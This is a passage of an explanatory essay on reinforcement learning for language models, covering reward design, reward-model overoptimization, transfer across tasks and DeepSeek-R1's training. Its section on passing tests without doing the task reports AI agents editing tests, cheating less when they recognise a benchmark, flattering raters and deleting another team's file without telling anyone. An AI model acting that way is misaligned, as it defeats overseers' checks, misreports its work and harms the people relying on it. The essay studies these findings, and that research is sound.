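Patel sees two advantages of this method over RLVR. It doesn't need a program to check the result, and it gives the student a signal at every token instead of once per attempt. It also avoids a problem with training on the session's transcript, which would teach the model to recite everything from the week even though only a few lessons matter.

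The experiment by Zhu, Alur and Kang supports using a detailed signal, since a model learned more from a teacher's signal at every token than from direct RL. But that teacher had itself learned from RL, not from reading about a week's work, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can draw the right lessons from one session.

This matters because self-distillation leaves the credit assignment problem to the teacher. If sales rise in a week with a new window display and unusually good weather, the teacher has to work out which was responsible, and training then makes its answer permanent. Patel imagines that users would give a thumbs-up before a model learned from a session. That would filter out some bad weeks, but training on the same kind of rating led GPT-4o to flatter people.

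The teacher's comments also become less useful once the student makes a mistake, because the teacher then has to comment on the rest of an attempt that it would never have written. One proposed solution is for the teacher to rewrite the attempt from the mistake onwards.

### Would a long enough memory do instead?

Some people at AI companies think models may not need to update their parameters after release. Patel describes their argument, then rejects it. New employees often take six months to become useful. If a model could hold six months of work in its context, it could learn the job from that context, as it already learns from a few pages of instructions. Contexts have been getting longer, and models have been getting better at using them.

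Memory is the main obstacle. A language model stores a set of numbers for every token in its context. For Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, Patel puts this at 320 kilobytes per token. A million tokens, or about an hour of video, would take up 320 gigabytes, and a working year of 2,000 hours would take up 640 terabytes. Pretraining compresses data far more. The same model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and its parameters have room for only 0.075 bits per token, about 35 million times less than the context uses.

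Newer designs store less per token, and an agent could keep written notes instead of a complete record. Patel doubts that notes can pass on a skill. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by having each student try it once and write down advice for the next. He seems right about skills that take practice, but much of what a new employee learns, such as who approves invoices, is easy to write down.

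Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Patel that a model may do worse on contexts longer than those it was trained on. Training on contexts that hold six months of work would bring back the original difficulty, because each attempt would take six months.

Learning by updating parameters takes far more examples than learning in context. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, updates a model from its users' behaviour, but that model handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns the same thing from everyone, namely which suggested edits people accept. A single office produces far less data about its own habits.

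Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed object more fundamentally to any model that stops learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a podcast about the company they founded to build continually learning agents, they defend the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator. On this view, an agent's knowledge is always an approximation, which the agent has to keep updating as its circumstances change. Sutton thinks the term "continual learning" should be unnecessary, because "all learning is continual".

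The hypothesis is a convincing argument against a fixed model with no memory. It is weaker against a model with a long context, which can update its knowledge by reading about its new circumstances, without changing its parameters. But a context is also limited, so an agent that stays in a job for years will eventually have to decide what to keep. It will then need to compress its experience, and changing its parameters is the most powerful known way to do that.

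Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. The published experiments support the narrower claim that small networks can keep learning new things.

### Where repetition still matters

Moderate extensions to reinforcement learning have made more progress on the amount of experience an agent needs than on any other obstacle in this area. EfficientZero needed 1/500 as much play as DQN to reach a similar median score, and it used no human games. Loss of plasticity also looks solvable, at least in small networks. Self-distillation is promising for language models, but it is part of a larger system, because the teacher can learn from a session only if pretraining has already taught it to read and reason.

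Credit assignment in a single long project has improved least. Value estimates, world models and repeated training on old recordings all work by finding situations that recur, so they can help with a year of running a shop only as far as its days are alike. They help little with the lease, which is signed once. People who have never signed a lease usually ask someone who has, or read about it, and so learn from many other people's attempts. A language model can do this through the text it has read, but an agent that learns only from its own experience cannot.

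## What if nobody can write down the reward?

RL could maximise a shop's profit because profit is a number, even if the owner has to wait a year to see how a decision affected it. But nobody has a formula for a good eulogy or sound legal advice, so no program can check whether an agent has produced either. When a program can check an agent's work, the agent may find a way to pass the check without doing the task. Some goals, such as making a shop both profitable and pleasant to work in, may not be possible to express as a single number.

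### Rewards for work that no program can check

Developers usually replace the missing program with another model. In RLHF, this is a reward model that has learned from people's comparisons. Another option is a judge model, a general language model that follows written instructions for grading. A rubric makes the judge's job more definite by splitting quality into smaller questions. If $c_i$ is 1 when an answer meets criterion $i$ and 0 when it does not, and $w_i$ is the weight of that criterion, the reward is

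$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose an agent has to write a letter telling a customer that a parcel will be late. A rubric gives 2 points for a new delivery date and 1 point each for an apology, a refund offer and a length under 200 words. A letter with everything except the refund offer gets 4/5, or 0.8. This partial credit gives the agent more information than a pass or a fail would. But the rubric has no criterion for whether the date is realistic, so a letter with an invented date scores as well as one with a realistic date.

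A stranger option is to reward the shape of a model's reasoning and ignore its content. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARL*, split each piece of reasoning into steps and group similar steps together, such as planning, calculating and checking. They link two groups if a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

$$r = \frac{C}{2} + \frac{1}{1+L}$$

where $C$ measures how often a group's neighbours are also linked to each other, and $L$ is the average number of links on the shortest path between two groups. Reasoning that goes from planning to calculating to checking and back to planning gets the full reward of 1, because every group is linked to every other. Without the return to planning, it gets only 0.43.

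This reward worked surprisingly well when Wang and colleagues used it to train a model with 4 billion parameters on open-ended requests, including creative writing, planning and advice. The model's scores on WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, rose by an average of 34.6% with PPO and 30.4% with GRPO. On mathematics, its average score rose from 64.5% to 72.2% with GRPO, compared with 71.7% for ordinary RLVR, which rewards correct answers. A reward that ignores content cannot teach a model what good advice is, so the model probably learned to make better use of what it already knew.

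WildBench uses a language model to grade answers, so the gains show that another model gave them higher scores. People do not always agree with a model's scores. CollabLLM's gains carried over to real users, but those of Lewis and colleagues' negotiating agents did not. The evidence is mixed, so a higher score from a model is a reason to test with people but can't replace that test.

### How far can an agent trust a learned reward?

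A reward model makes mistakes, and an agent trained hard to raise its score will exploit them. To measure the damage, researchers need to know the true quality of many answers, and having people rate them is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large reward model in place of the human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then used RL to train a language model to score well with the smaller models.

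The smaller models' scores kept rising during training, but true quality rose and then fell. It closely followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model. The slope of this curve is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero puts the peak at

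$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. Quality peaks at $d = 2.7$, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), where the gain is 1.36. At $d = 7.4$, or about 55 nats, the gain is gone, and further training makes the model worse than at the start. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.4 in this example moves the peak to 20 nats and raises the gain to 1.79.

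Such a fall can happen with answer length, for example. If the longer answer is better in every comparison, a reward model may learn that longer is always better. The agent then writes longer and longer answers, far longer than any in the data, and eventually they get worse. A KL penalty did not solve this problem in Gao and colleagues' experiments. It had about the same effect as stopping training early, although they suspected this result depended on their settings.

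The problem is not peculiar to RL. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one with the highest score. Nothing is trained, yet true quality again rises and then falls as $n$ grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve as for RL fits methods such as DPO, which learn from preferences without a separate reward model. (A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact formula matters less than the hump.)

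More human ratings help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that no method can gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

from $M$ comparisons. Here $K$ is the KL divergence from the starting model, $\sigma$ is the spread in quality among answers, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given request. Even if every answer is relevant, 300,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 5.2 times the spread, and 3 million allow 5.6 times. Ten times as many ratings therefore raise the ceiling by only 8%. Moving further than about 13 nats from the starting model does not raise the ceiling at all with 300,000 comparisons.

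The proof assumes that the quality of each answer is unrelated to the quality of the others, whereas real reward models can generalise from one answer to similar ones. Still, in experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable quality grew about as slowly as the theory predicts. In these experiments, Aouad and colleagues used a large model in place of human raters and selected answers from a fixed model instead of training one.

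None of these experiments measures the gap between what people rate highly and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. The raters watched through a camera and approved. The reward model predicted their ratings correctly, and more ratings of the same kind would only have made the false grasp more convincing.

### Passing the test without doing the task

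Checking answers with a program avoids the reward model's errors, but the program can still accept a bad solution. For example, a programming agent that has to make ten tests pass can edit the tests instead of repairing the code. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Current models differ widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the security company's own tests, covers 20 models in 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't tell anyone.

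The ranking is less precise than it looks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model may also have a low rate because it recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small and tentative experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 was given a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (57% and 53%).

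Cheating is also hard to count. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to search the records of its cybersecurity tests for banned actions. This monitor can miss some, so AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the measured cheating rates as lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five leading models in those tests cheated.

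What an agent is told about the check affects its behaviour. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models. When agents were told that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. Some of these agents were later given a new problem with no record of other agents' work, and 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had never seen a cheat.

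These tests used finished models, so they cannot show how much of the cheating came from RL. Developers train all the leading models partly with RL, yet cheating rates range from 0.8% to 62.8%, so cheating seems to depend heavily on how they do it. Faisal does mention Anthropic research from August 2026 in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

A reward can also fall short when the model doesn't cheat and the check works perfectly. People often hope that a model trained to reason its way to correct answers will produce reasoning they can inspect. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of reasoning task. They checked whether the model used its reasoning by cutting the reasoning off at each token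 and measuring how likely the model already was to give its final answer. They checked whether the reasoning was complete by deleting the answer from it and giving the rest to a second model, with and without the question. If the second model needed the question to reach the same answer, the reasoning was incomplete.

During RLVR, the model's reliance on its reasoning fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and the completeness of the reasoning fell on 17. On tasks where both ended up low, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so the written reasoning added little. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

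The model had learned to produce only what was rewarded, so Yu and colleagues added the two measures to the reward. Its reasoning became more readable, with no loss of accuracy. Training the model to imitate a few good worked solutions before RL also helped. These results are encouraging for any quality that people can think of and measure beforehand.

### Goals that do not fit into one number

RL normally assumes a Markov reward, which depends only on the current situation and action. A Markov reward cannot express some simple goals. Suppose a writer has to spell "colour" and then "centre", and may use British or American spelling as long as both words match. The British spelling of "centre" must earn a higher reward than the American one if the first word was British, and a lower reward if it was American. A Markov reward cannot do both because it depends only on how the second word is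 spelled.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), by Abel and colleagues, considers three ways of describing a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of events. It proves that, for each, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. The paper also provides efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists and report if none does.

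The usual reply is to include more in the situation. If it includes the spelling of the first word, a reward for matching it is easy to write. A language model's situation already includes everything it has written so far, so the spelling example is not an obstacle. But an agent learns from situations that recur, and the more history a situation contains, the less often it recurs.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) examines goals that are closer to what people care about. Some involve risk. A shop owner may prefer a certain profit of £10,000 to an even chance of gaining £50,000 or losing £20,000 because the loss would mean bankruptcy, even though the gamble is worth £15,000 on average. Others, called modal goals, concern what an agent could do rather than what it does. For example, a robot may have to always be able to get back to its charger. Here too, it can help to include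 extra information in the situation, such as the money left in the bank or whether a route to the charger is open, provided that somebody can work this out.

In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), a reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent with several objectives should keep a separate reward for each instead of combining them into a single number. Suppose one plan for a shop scores 10 for profit and 0 for staff welfare, a second scores 0 and 10, and a third scores 4 and 4. Many owners would choose the third plan, but no weighted sum would select it. If the weights add up to 1, the third plan always scores 4, while one of the other two scores at least 5. An agent that keeps the rewards separate can also adjust more easily when the owner's priorities change.

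A defender of the single number can answer that the sum was a poor choice. If each plan is scored by the lower of its two results, the scores are 0, 0 and 4, and the balanced plan wins. That is still one number, although the agent now has to keep track of both running totals. So the example shows that it is easy to combine objectives badly, but it doesn't show that no single number could represent the owner's preference. The argument about changing priorities still holds, because an agent that has only seen the combined number has to learn again when the combination changes.

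Separate rewards can be useful in practice too. Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues (2026), in *G3PO*, train a model with both a check for correct answers and a learned score for the quality of its reasoning. Instead of adding the two, they rank a group of attempts by correctness first and use the score only to break ties. The attempt with rank $\rho$ in a group of $G$ then gets the advantage

$$A = 2 - (\rho - 1)\frac{4}{G-1}$$

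Suppose three of six attempts are correct, but a wrong one has the highest score for reasoning. Ranking by score alone would give the wrong attempt an advantage of +2. Ranking all correct attempts above wrong ones puts it fourth, with an advantage of −0.4.

One of their tasks was to judge whether flaws in a clinical trial could have biased its results. The untrained model agreed with the expert label 35.0% of the time. Training on the learned score alone raised this to 54.7%, on correctness alone to 57.7%, and on both, in that order, to 59.5%. On medical questions, accuracy rose from 60.0% to 62.7% with correctness alone and to 65.2% with both. These tasks have known answers, so they are easier to reward than a eulogy, but the results show that training on a rough judgement of quality as well as an exact check can work better than training on the exact check alone.

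Some goals apply to a set of attempts as a whole. In a podcast with Patel, John Schulman, who led the RLHF work behind ChatGPT and is one of Gao's co-authors, said that models trained with RL keep reusing the same plots and character names in their stories. 张 recounts the conversation in Chinese in *我们距离RSI还有多远？*. Rewarding each story separately doesn't encourage variety, because a model can get the highest possible average by always writing its highest-scoring story. Developers could score stories in batches and reward differences between them, but first somebody has to notice that variety is missing and decide how much readers want.

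### Who decides what to reward?

Schulman thinks this kind of decision may be the last part of AI development left to people, even if AI does all the technical work. In 张's account, he says companies need large teams for the later stages of training because people must judge how a model should behave in countless situations. Another guest, Charlie O'Neill of the AI company Baseten, made a similar point about science. Once researchers settled on predicting the next token, they could measure progress and automate much of the work. But choosing that goal took intuition, and he doubts anyone could have specified it as a target beforehand.

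A model that learns what people want could make some of these decisions. Silver and Sutton, for example, propose a network that turns a user's wishes into a reward. But somebody still has to choose whose reactions the network learns from and how long it waits for them, and OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows that this choice can matter a lot.

Any method that optimises towards a goal faces most of this difficulty. Best-of-$n$ sampling exploits a faulty reward model without any training, and the ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derive applies however the answers are chosen. A company that pays its salespeople only by the number of contracts has the same problem. The restriction to Markov rewards does come from how RL states its problems, but describing the situation more fully removes much of it.

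A badly chosen goal is more dangerous in RL than in imitation. Training a model to copy good letters doesn't make it search for letters that fool a judge, while training an agent to maximise the judge's score reinforces any trick it finds, including tricks that no person has ever used. Imitation still requires somebody to decide which letters are good, but they can pick examples without having to say what makes them good.

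## Do skills learned from reward carry over to new tasks?

Transfer is when skills learned on some tasks carry over to others. With strong enough transfer, an agent might not need to practise writing eulogies or winning elections. Developers could use RL only on tasks that are easy to check and repeat, and the trained model would be able to do the other tasks too.

According to *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the leading AI companies' main bet is that skills learned from reward will carry over to new tasks. They train models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of environments, and expect general problem-solving skills to follow, such as how to keep a vague project moving for weeks despite mistakes. On this view, it hardly matters that training takes far more practice than a person would need, because a company pays for the training once and spreads the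 cost over billions of sessions. How quickly the finished model learns within a session matters much more. Patel doubts the bet, but says that if it succeeds, a model dropped into Texas in 1948 should give better advice about winning a Senate seat than Lyndon Johnson, who won one there that year.

Most experiments test transfer between much more similar tasks. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Paying Less Generalization Tax* that an agent trained to shop on Amazon and tested on eBay faces nearly the same task, whereas going from shopping to mathematics is a much bigger change. They say that much of the reported evidence that RL generalises comes from tests on similar tasks, like the shopping example.

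### From game levels to families of games

Transfer used to be a weak point of RL. OpenAI's Procgen (2019) is a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, so researchers can train an agent on some levels and test it on others. Agents trained on only a few hundred levels usually did much worse on new ones, and in some games agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do equally well on both.

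DeepMind tried far more variety with XLand (2021), a simulated three-dimensional world in which a program generates an enormous number of games. Agents trained there could play some games they had never seen. A successor agent, AdA (2023), could also remember its earlier attempts at a game. In a new game it experimented and improved within a few attempts, about as fast as people did, without any change to its parameters.

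Because AdA was trained without human data, it is the best evidence that a moderate extension of RL can produce an agent that learns quickly. But its test games came from the same generator as its training games and had the same kinds of objects and the same physics.

### Reward and imitation under changed rules

Studies of language models usually compare RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained an 11-billion-parameter model with each method, using equal computation. One task was a card game where the model had to make 24 from four cards. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10, so a king, a queen and two twos gave 10 + 10 + 2 + 2. In the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13, so the same cards needed a new solution, such as 13 + 12 − 2/2. The instructions stated the rule each time.

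The other task was to follow directions through city streets. The model learned to answer with compass points and then had to answer with "left" and "right". The researchers also changed what the model saw, from black suits to red and from New York to other cities. The table shows percentage scores under the changed conditions.

| Change at the test | Before either training | After RL | After SFT |
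|---|---|---|---|
| Face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| "Left" and "right" replace compass points | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Red suits replace black | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Other cities replace New York | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

RL improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But RL's gain on the changed card rule was small and depended on letting the model revise its answers after feedback. In a separate comparison, the gain was 6 points with ten rounds of checking and only half a point with one. RL also needed some imitation training first, because otherwise the model gave such long, unfocused answers that it earned no useful rewards. Too much imitation training, however, did damage that RL could not undo.

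*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) repeated the experiment and found that SFT models soon stopped following the instructions. It suggests that the gap between SFT and RL arose because the training prompt never changed. If every example says that a king counts as 10, a model can learn to imitate them without using the rule. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites work in which imitation with varied prompts generalised better than RL. Still, the RL model had also trained under only one rule, and it did not fail in the same way.

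### From mathematics to other subjects

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested transfer across subjects. They first examined more than 20 published models that were good at mathematics. Those trained with RL usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained with SFT often lost some. To rule out other differences between the models, they then trained two copies of one 14-billion-parameter base model on mathematics alone. One copy imitated a larger model's solutions, and the other received rewards for correct answers.

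Both copies became much better at mathematics and improved on average at other kinds of reasoning. But in programming, the score rose from 29.7% to 40.6% with RL and fell to 21.9% with SFT. On tests that need little reasoning, such as answering questions about a conversation, the average rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with RL and fell to 21.1% with SFT.

The SFT model had picked up habits that did not suit the new tasks. When asked to write a resignation email, it filled its reply with words like "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a long calculation. SFT had shifted the rank of 158 tokens relative to the base model, while RL had shifted 14. *RL's Razor* likewise found that RL stays closer to the starting model. Part of RL's advantage is therefore that it does less harm. The RL model's score for following instructions barely changed, from 69.2% before training to 70.0% after.

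In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) question whether the comparison was fair, because a model trained with RL usually makes several attempts at each question, while an SFT model sees one solution. They used SFT to train a model on about 138,000 attempts, as many as RL had used. Most of these attempts had wrong final answers but may have contained useful steps. SFT on mathematics then transferred to other subjects about as well as RL, and better than RL with the best mixture of data. The researchers attribute this to rare solution methods, which a small dataset leaves out.

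This result suggests that transfer comes from the variety of attempts a model learns from, rather than from anything specific to the policy gradient. It isn't an argument for skipping RL, because the best mixture took 90% of its attempts from a model already trained with RL.

The size of the transfer is also doubtful. In the same experiments, RL on mathematics raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, from 9.2% to 45.7%. Guessing would get about 10%. The model cannot have learned law or biology from mathematics problems, so it probably already had the information to answer many of the questions and learned to give the answers in a form the grading program could read. On C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, the model started at 40.1% and gained only 3.5 points.

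### From checkable tasks to conversation

The bet requires skills to carry over from tasks that a program can check to tasks that it cannot. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where and What to Reward?* by training copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model with the same RL algorithm on 5,000 prompts each. One copy solved mathematics problems, and a program checked its answers. Another replied to open-ended requests, and a reward model scored its replies. The table compares them with General-Reasoner, an existing model trained from the same base on 230,000 checkable questions from many subjects. The conversation score is the share of replies that a judge model preferred to GPT-4's.

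| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 64.2 |
| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.0 | 85.4 | 65.0 |
| Open-ended requests, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics improved programming by 24 points. Better formatting explains little of the improvement, at least in mathematics, where the untrained model lost only 1.8% of problems to badly presented answers. Training reduced its reasoning errors from 26.6% to 19.6%.

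Training on open-ended requests improved performance in mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did. If the subject of the training hardly matters, RL was probably making better use of abilities from pretraining. Yin and colleagues also found that 1,000 prompts were enough for most of the gain on checkable tasks. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, also supports this explanation. It reports strong transfer among mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining data, and very little in abstract logic, which is rarer there.

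The conversation column matters most for the bet. Training on checkable tasks improved conversation a good deal, but the model still scored about 15 points below the one trained on conversation. Using 46 times as many questions from more subjects did not close the gap. The models were small and a language model judged them, so the result may not hold for models as large as those of the leading companies.

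### From one environment to another

Agents that act over many steps transfer less well. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models in one of five text-based environments and tested them in the other four. The environments included an online shop, a search engine, a household and a grid world called BabyAI. Skills transferred very well within an environment: a model trained only on easy shopping tasks went from 17.4% to 77.5% on hard ones. But the larger model gained an average of only 3.4 points in new environments, compared with 41 points in the one where it had trained.

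Some skills carried over. Training with the search engine raised the shopping score from 28.6% to 47.1%, because the agent had learned to search for key details instead of pasting in the whole request. But training in BabyAI lowered the shopping score to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and the agent had come to rely on the list.

Jiang and colleagues call one model more general than another if it reaches an acceptable level on more tasks and does at least as well on the tasks the other could already do. By this standard, the BabyAI agent had learned a new skill without becoming more general.

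Training in several environments worked much better. A model that learned shopping and then a crafting game scored 82.5% on the game and lost only 0.2 points on shopping. One policy can therefore hold many skills, but this helps only with tasks for which somebody can build an environment. It doesn't show whether those skills carry over to other tasks.

Transfer also depends on the training environment, but resemblance to the new task is a poor guide for choosing one. Liu and colleagues found that training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared an agent for a simulated science laboratory better than training in a simulated household, even though the household looks more like a laboratory. The environments that transferred best tended to give the agent a lot of information to sort through and to require long plans. Adding irrelevant details to an environment's descriptions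 improved transfer, presumably because the agent had to learn what to ignore. But in the team's early experiments, scores in unfamiliar environments fell as RL training continued, so the aim was mostly to limit the loss.

### From short tasks to long ones

A model that can run a shop for a day might still be unable to run it for a year. *h1* (2025), a paper about training models on progressively longer problems, separates two skills. One is the chance $p$ of getting a single step right, and the other is a factor $\sigma_j$ for coping with everything that has come before step $j$. On the natural reading, the chance of completing $h$ steps is

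$$\prod_{j=1}^{h} p\,\sigma_j$$

Suppose training on ten-step tasks makes the first ten steps perfect, so $p$ is 1. If $\sigma_j$ is still 0.9 for each of the next ten steps, the model finishes 35% of twenty-step tasks. The theory assumes that training on shorter tasks cannot improve $\sigma_j$ for later steps, so we cannot use it to test whether that is true.

Patel suspects that training on short tasks does not fully carry over to long ones. He took Dario Amodei's remark about long contexts as a hint of this, but admitted that he might be reading too much into it. The experiment with invented algebra is evidence against his suspicion, because practice on single operations carried over to longer expressions as if $\sigma_j$ were close to 1. But those expressions had at most five operations, far fewer than the number of steps in running a shop for a year.

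### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a model can learn something new within a session. The model sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured squares and a list of permitted actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to work them out by experimenting. People can solve all the games, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people playing for the first time.

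Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose very fast in 2026. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports best verified scores of 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July, the latter by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup (ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*) and 100% on the adapted one (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026).

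The standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves its reasoning between requests and compresses the history when it gets long. The difference of 37 points for GPT-6 Astra therefore came from better memory during the game, with no extra training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same change for GPT-5.6. Zeng and colleagues also left the models' parameters alone. They had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened and plan with it, which brought the score to 99% on the public games. (Their system replayed its weaker games with a second model and kept the better result.)

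Memory does not explain the rise from 7.78% to 62.7% on the standard setup. GPT-6 Astra was clearly the better model, but the cause could be RL, pretraining, practice on similar puzzles or some combination. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) complained that little was known about how the system works, and said the key question was how robustly it could model new environments. If OpenAI had trained it on thousands of similar games, the result would, like AdA's, show impressive learning within a familiar family of tasks.

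Another competition entry, published in more detail, also leaves open whether skills learned from reward carry over to new tasks. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open model that recorded confirmed rules and useful scripts in its own files. Nothing was trained on the test games. One of the entries switched after six hours to parameters trained with RL, but Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component.

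Results on ARC-AGI-3 show that current systems can work out unfamiliar rules very efficiently, which is a large part of what the bet is supposed to produce, but they don't show that RL gave the systems this ability.

### Many suitable environments, or only a few?

Whether reinforcement learning leads to general intelligence depends partly on how many training environments favour general skills over narrow ones. Perhaps almost any rich collection of tasks does, because general skills are the easiest way to do well at all of them. Or perhaps a learner can do well at most collections with a large stock of narrow skills, and only a few unusual collections require general ones.

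The history of AI supports the second view. People once expected that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess or Go well, but RL produced programs that played them well and could do nothing else. Animal evolution may also support this view. Suppose elephants could have as many neurons as they could use, without needing more energy, and had another hundred million years to evolve. They would probably get better at what elephants already do, but it is far from clear that they would ever do physics. Human intelligence may have needed an unusual combination of hands, speech, long childhoods and large groups.

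Developers have an advantage over evolution because they can start with human text. A model trained on physics texts doesn't need an environment in which it would have to discover physics itself. This makes the first view more plausible for larger systems than for agents that learn from reward alone. It also fits the evidence that RL transfers best between subjects that pretraining covers well.

In Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Beren Millidge, the chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, described how the bet could fail. AI might become extremely good at everything in benchmarks and training environments, while a gap remained between those environments and the real world. Millidge considered this unlikely because RL already generalises in practice. John Schulman agreed that it could happen, and added that models may still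 be held back by their weakest skills, such as judgement or checking their own work.

The experiments support Millidge's optimism about new versions of a task and about subjects that a model has read a lot about. They give much less reason to expect that practice at programming will teach a model to win elections. Patel calls this an open empirical question, and it will probably stay open until models have done such work long enough for us to judge them by the results.

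## What does reinforcement learning do inside a larger system?

The models in these transfer experiments had all been trained on a great deal of text before RL began, so their scores reflect both RL and the earlier training. DeepSeek-R1 is a good system for separating the two effects, because *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the journal version of the original paper, gives test scores after every stage of its training.

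### DeepSeek-R1, stage by stage

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, has 671 billion parameters and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. DeepSeek did not deliberately add text written by other models, but some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the base model had therefore seen much step-by-step reasoning and could already write plausible solutions, and RL could pick out the good ones.

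DeepSeek then trained this model with GRPO, without any worked solutions, to produce R1-Zero. The reward gave equal weight to getting the final answer right and to putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. Over 10,400 updates, the model's average score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average for human competitors. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised the score to 86.7%.

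R1-Zero's reasoning also grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. Nobody rewarded these words, so RL must have reinforced them because they tended to appear in successful attempts. But DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt after 8,200 updates, and both the scores and the length of the answers jumped at that point, so some of the late improvement came from the higher limit.

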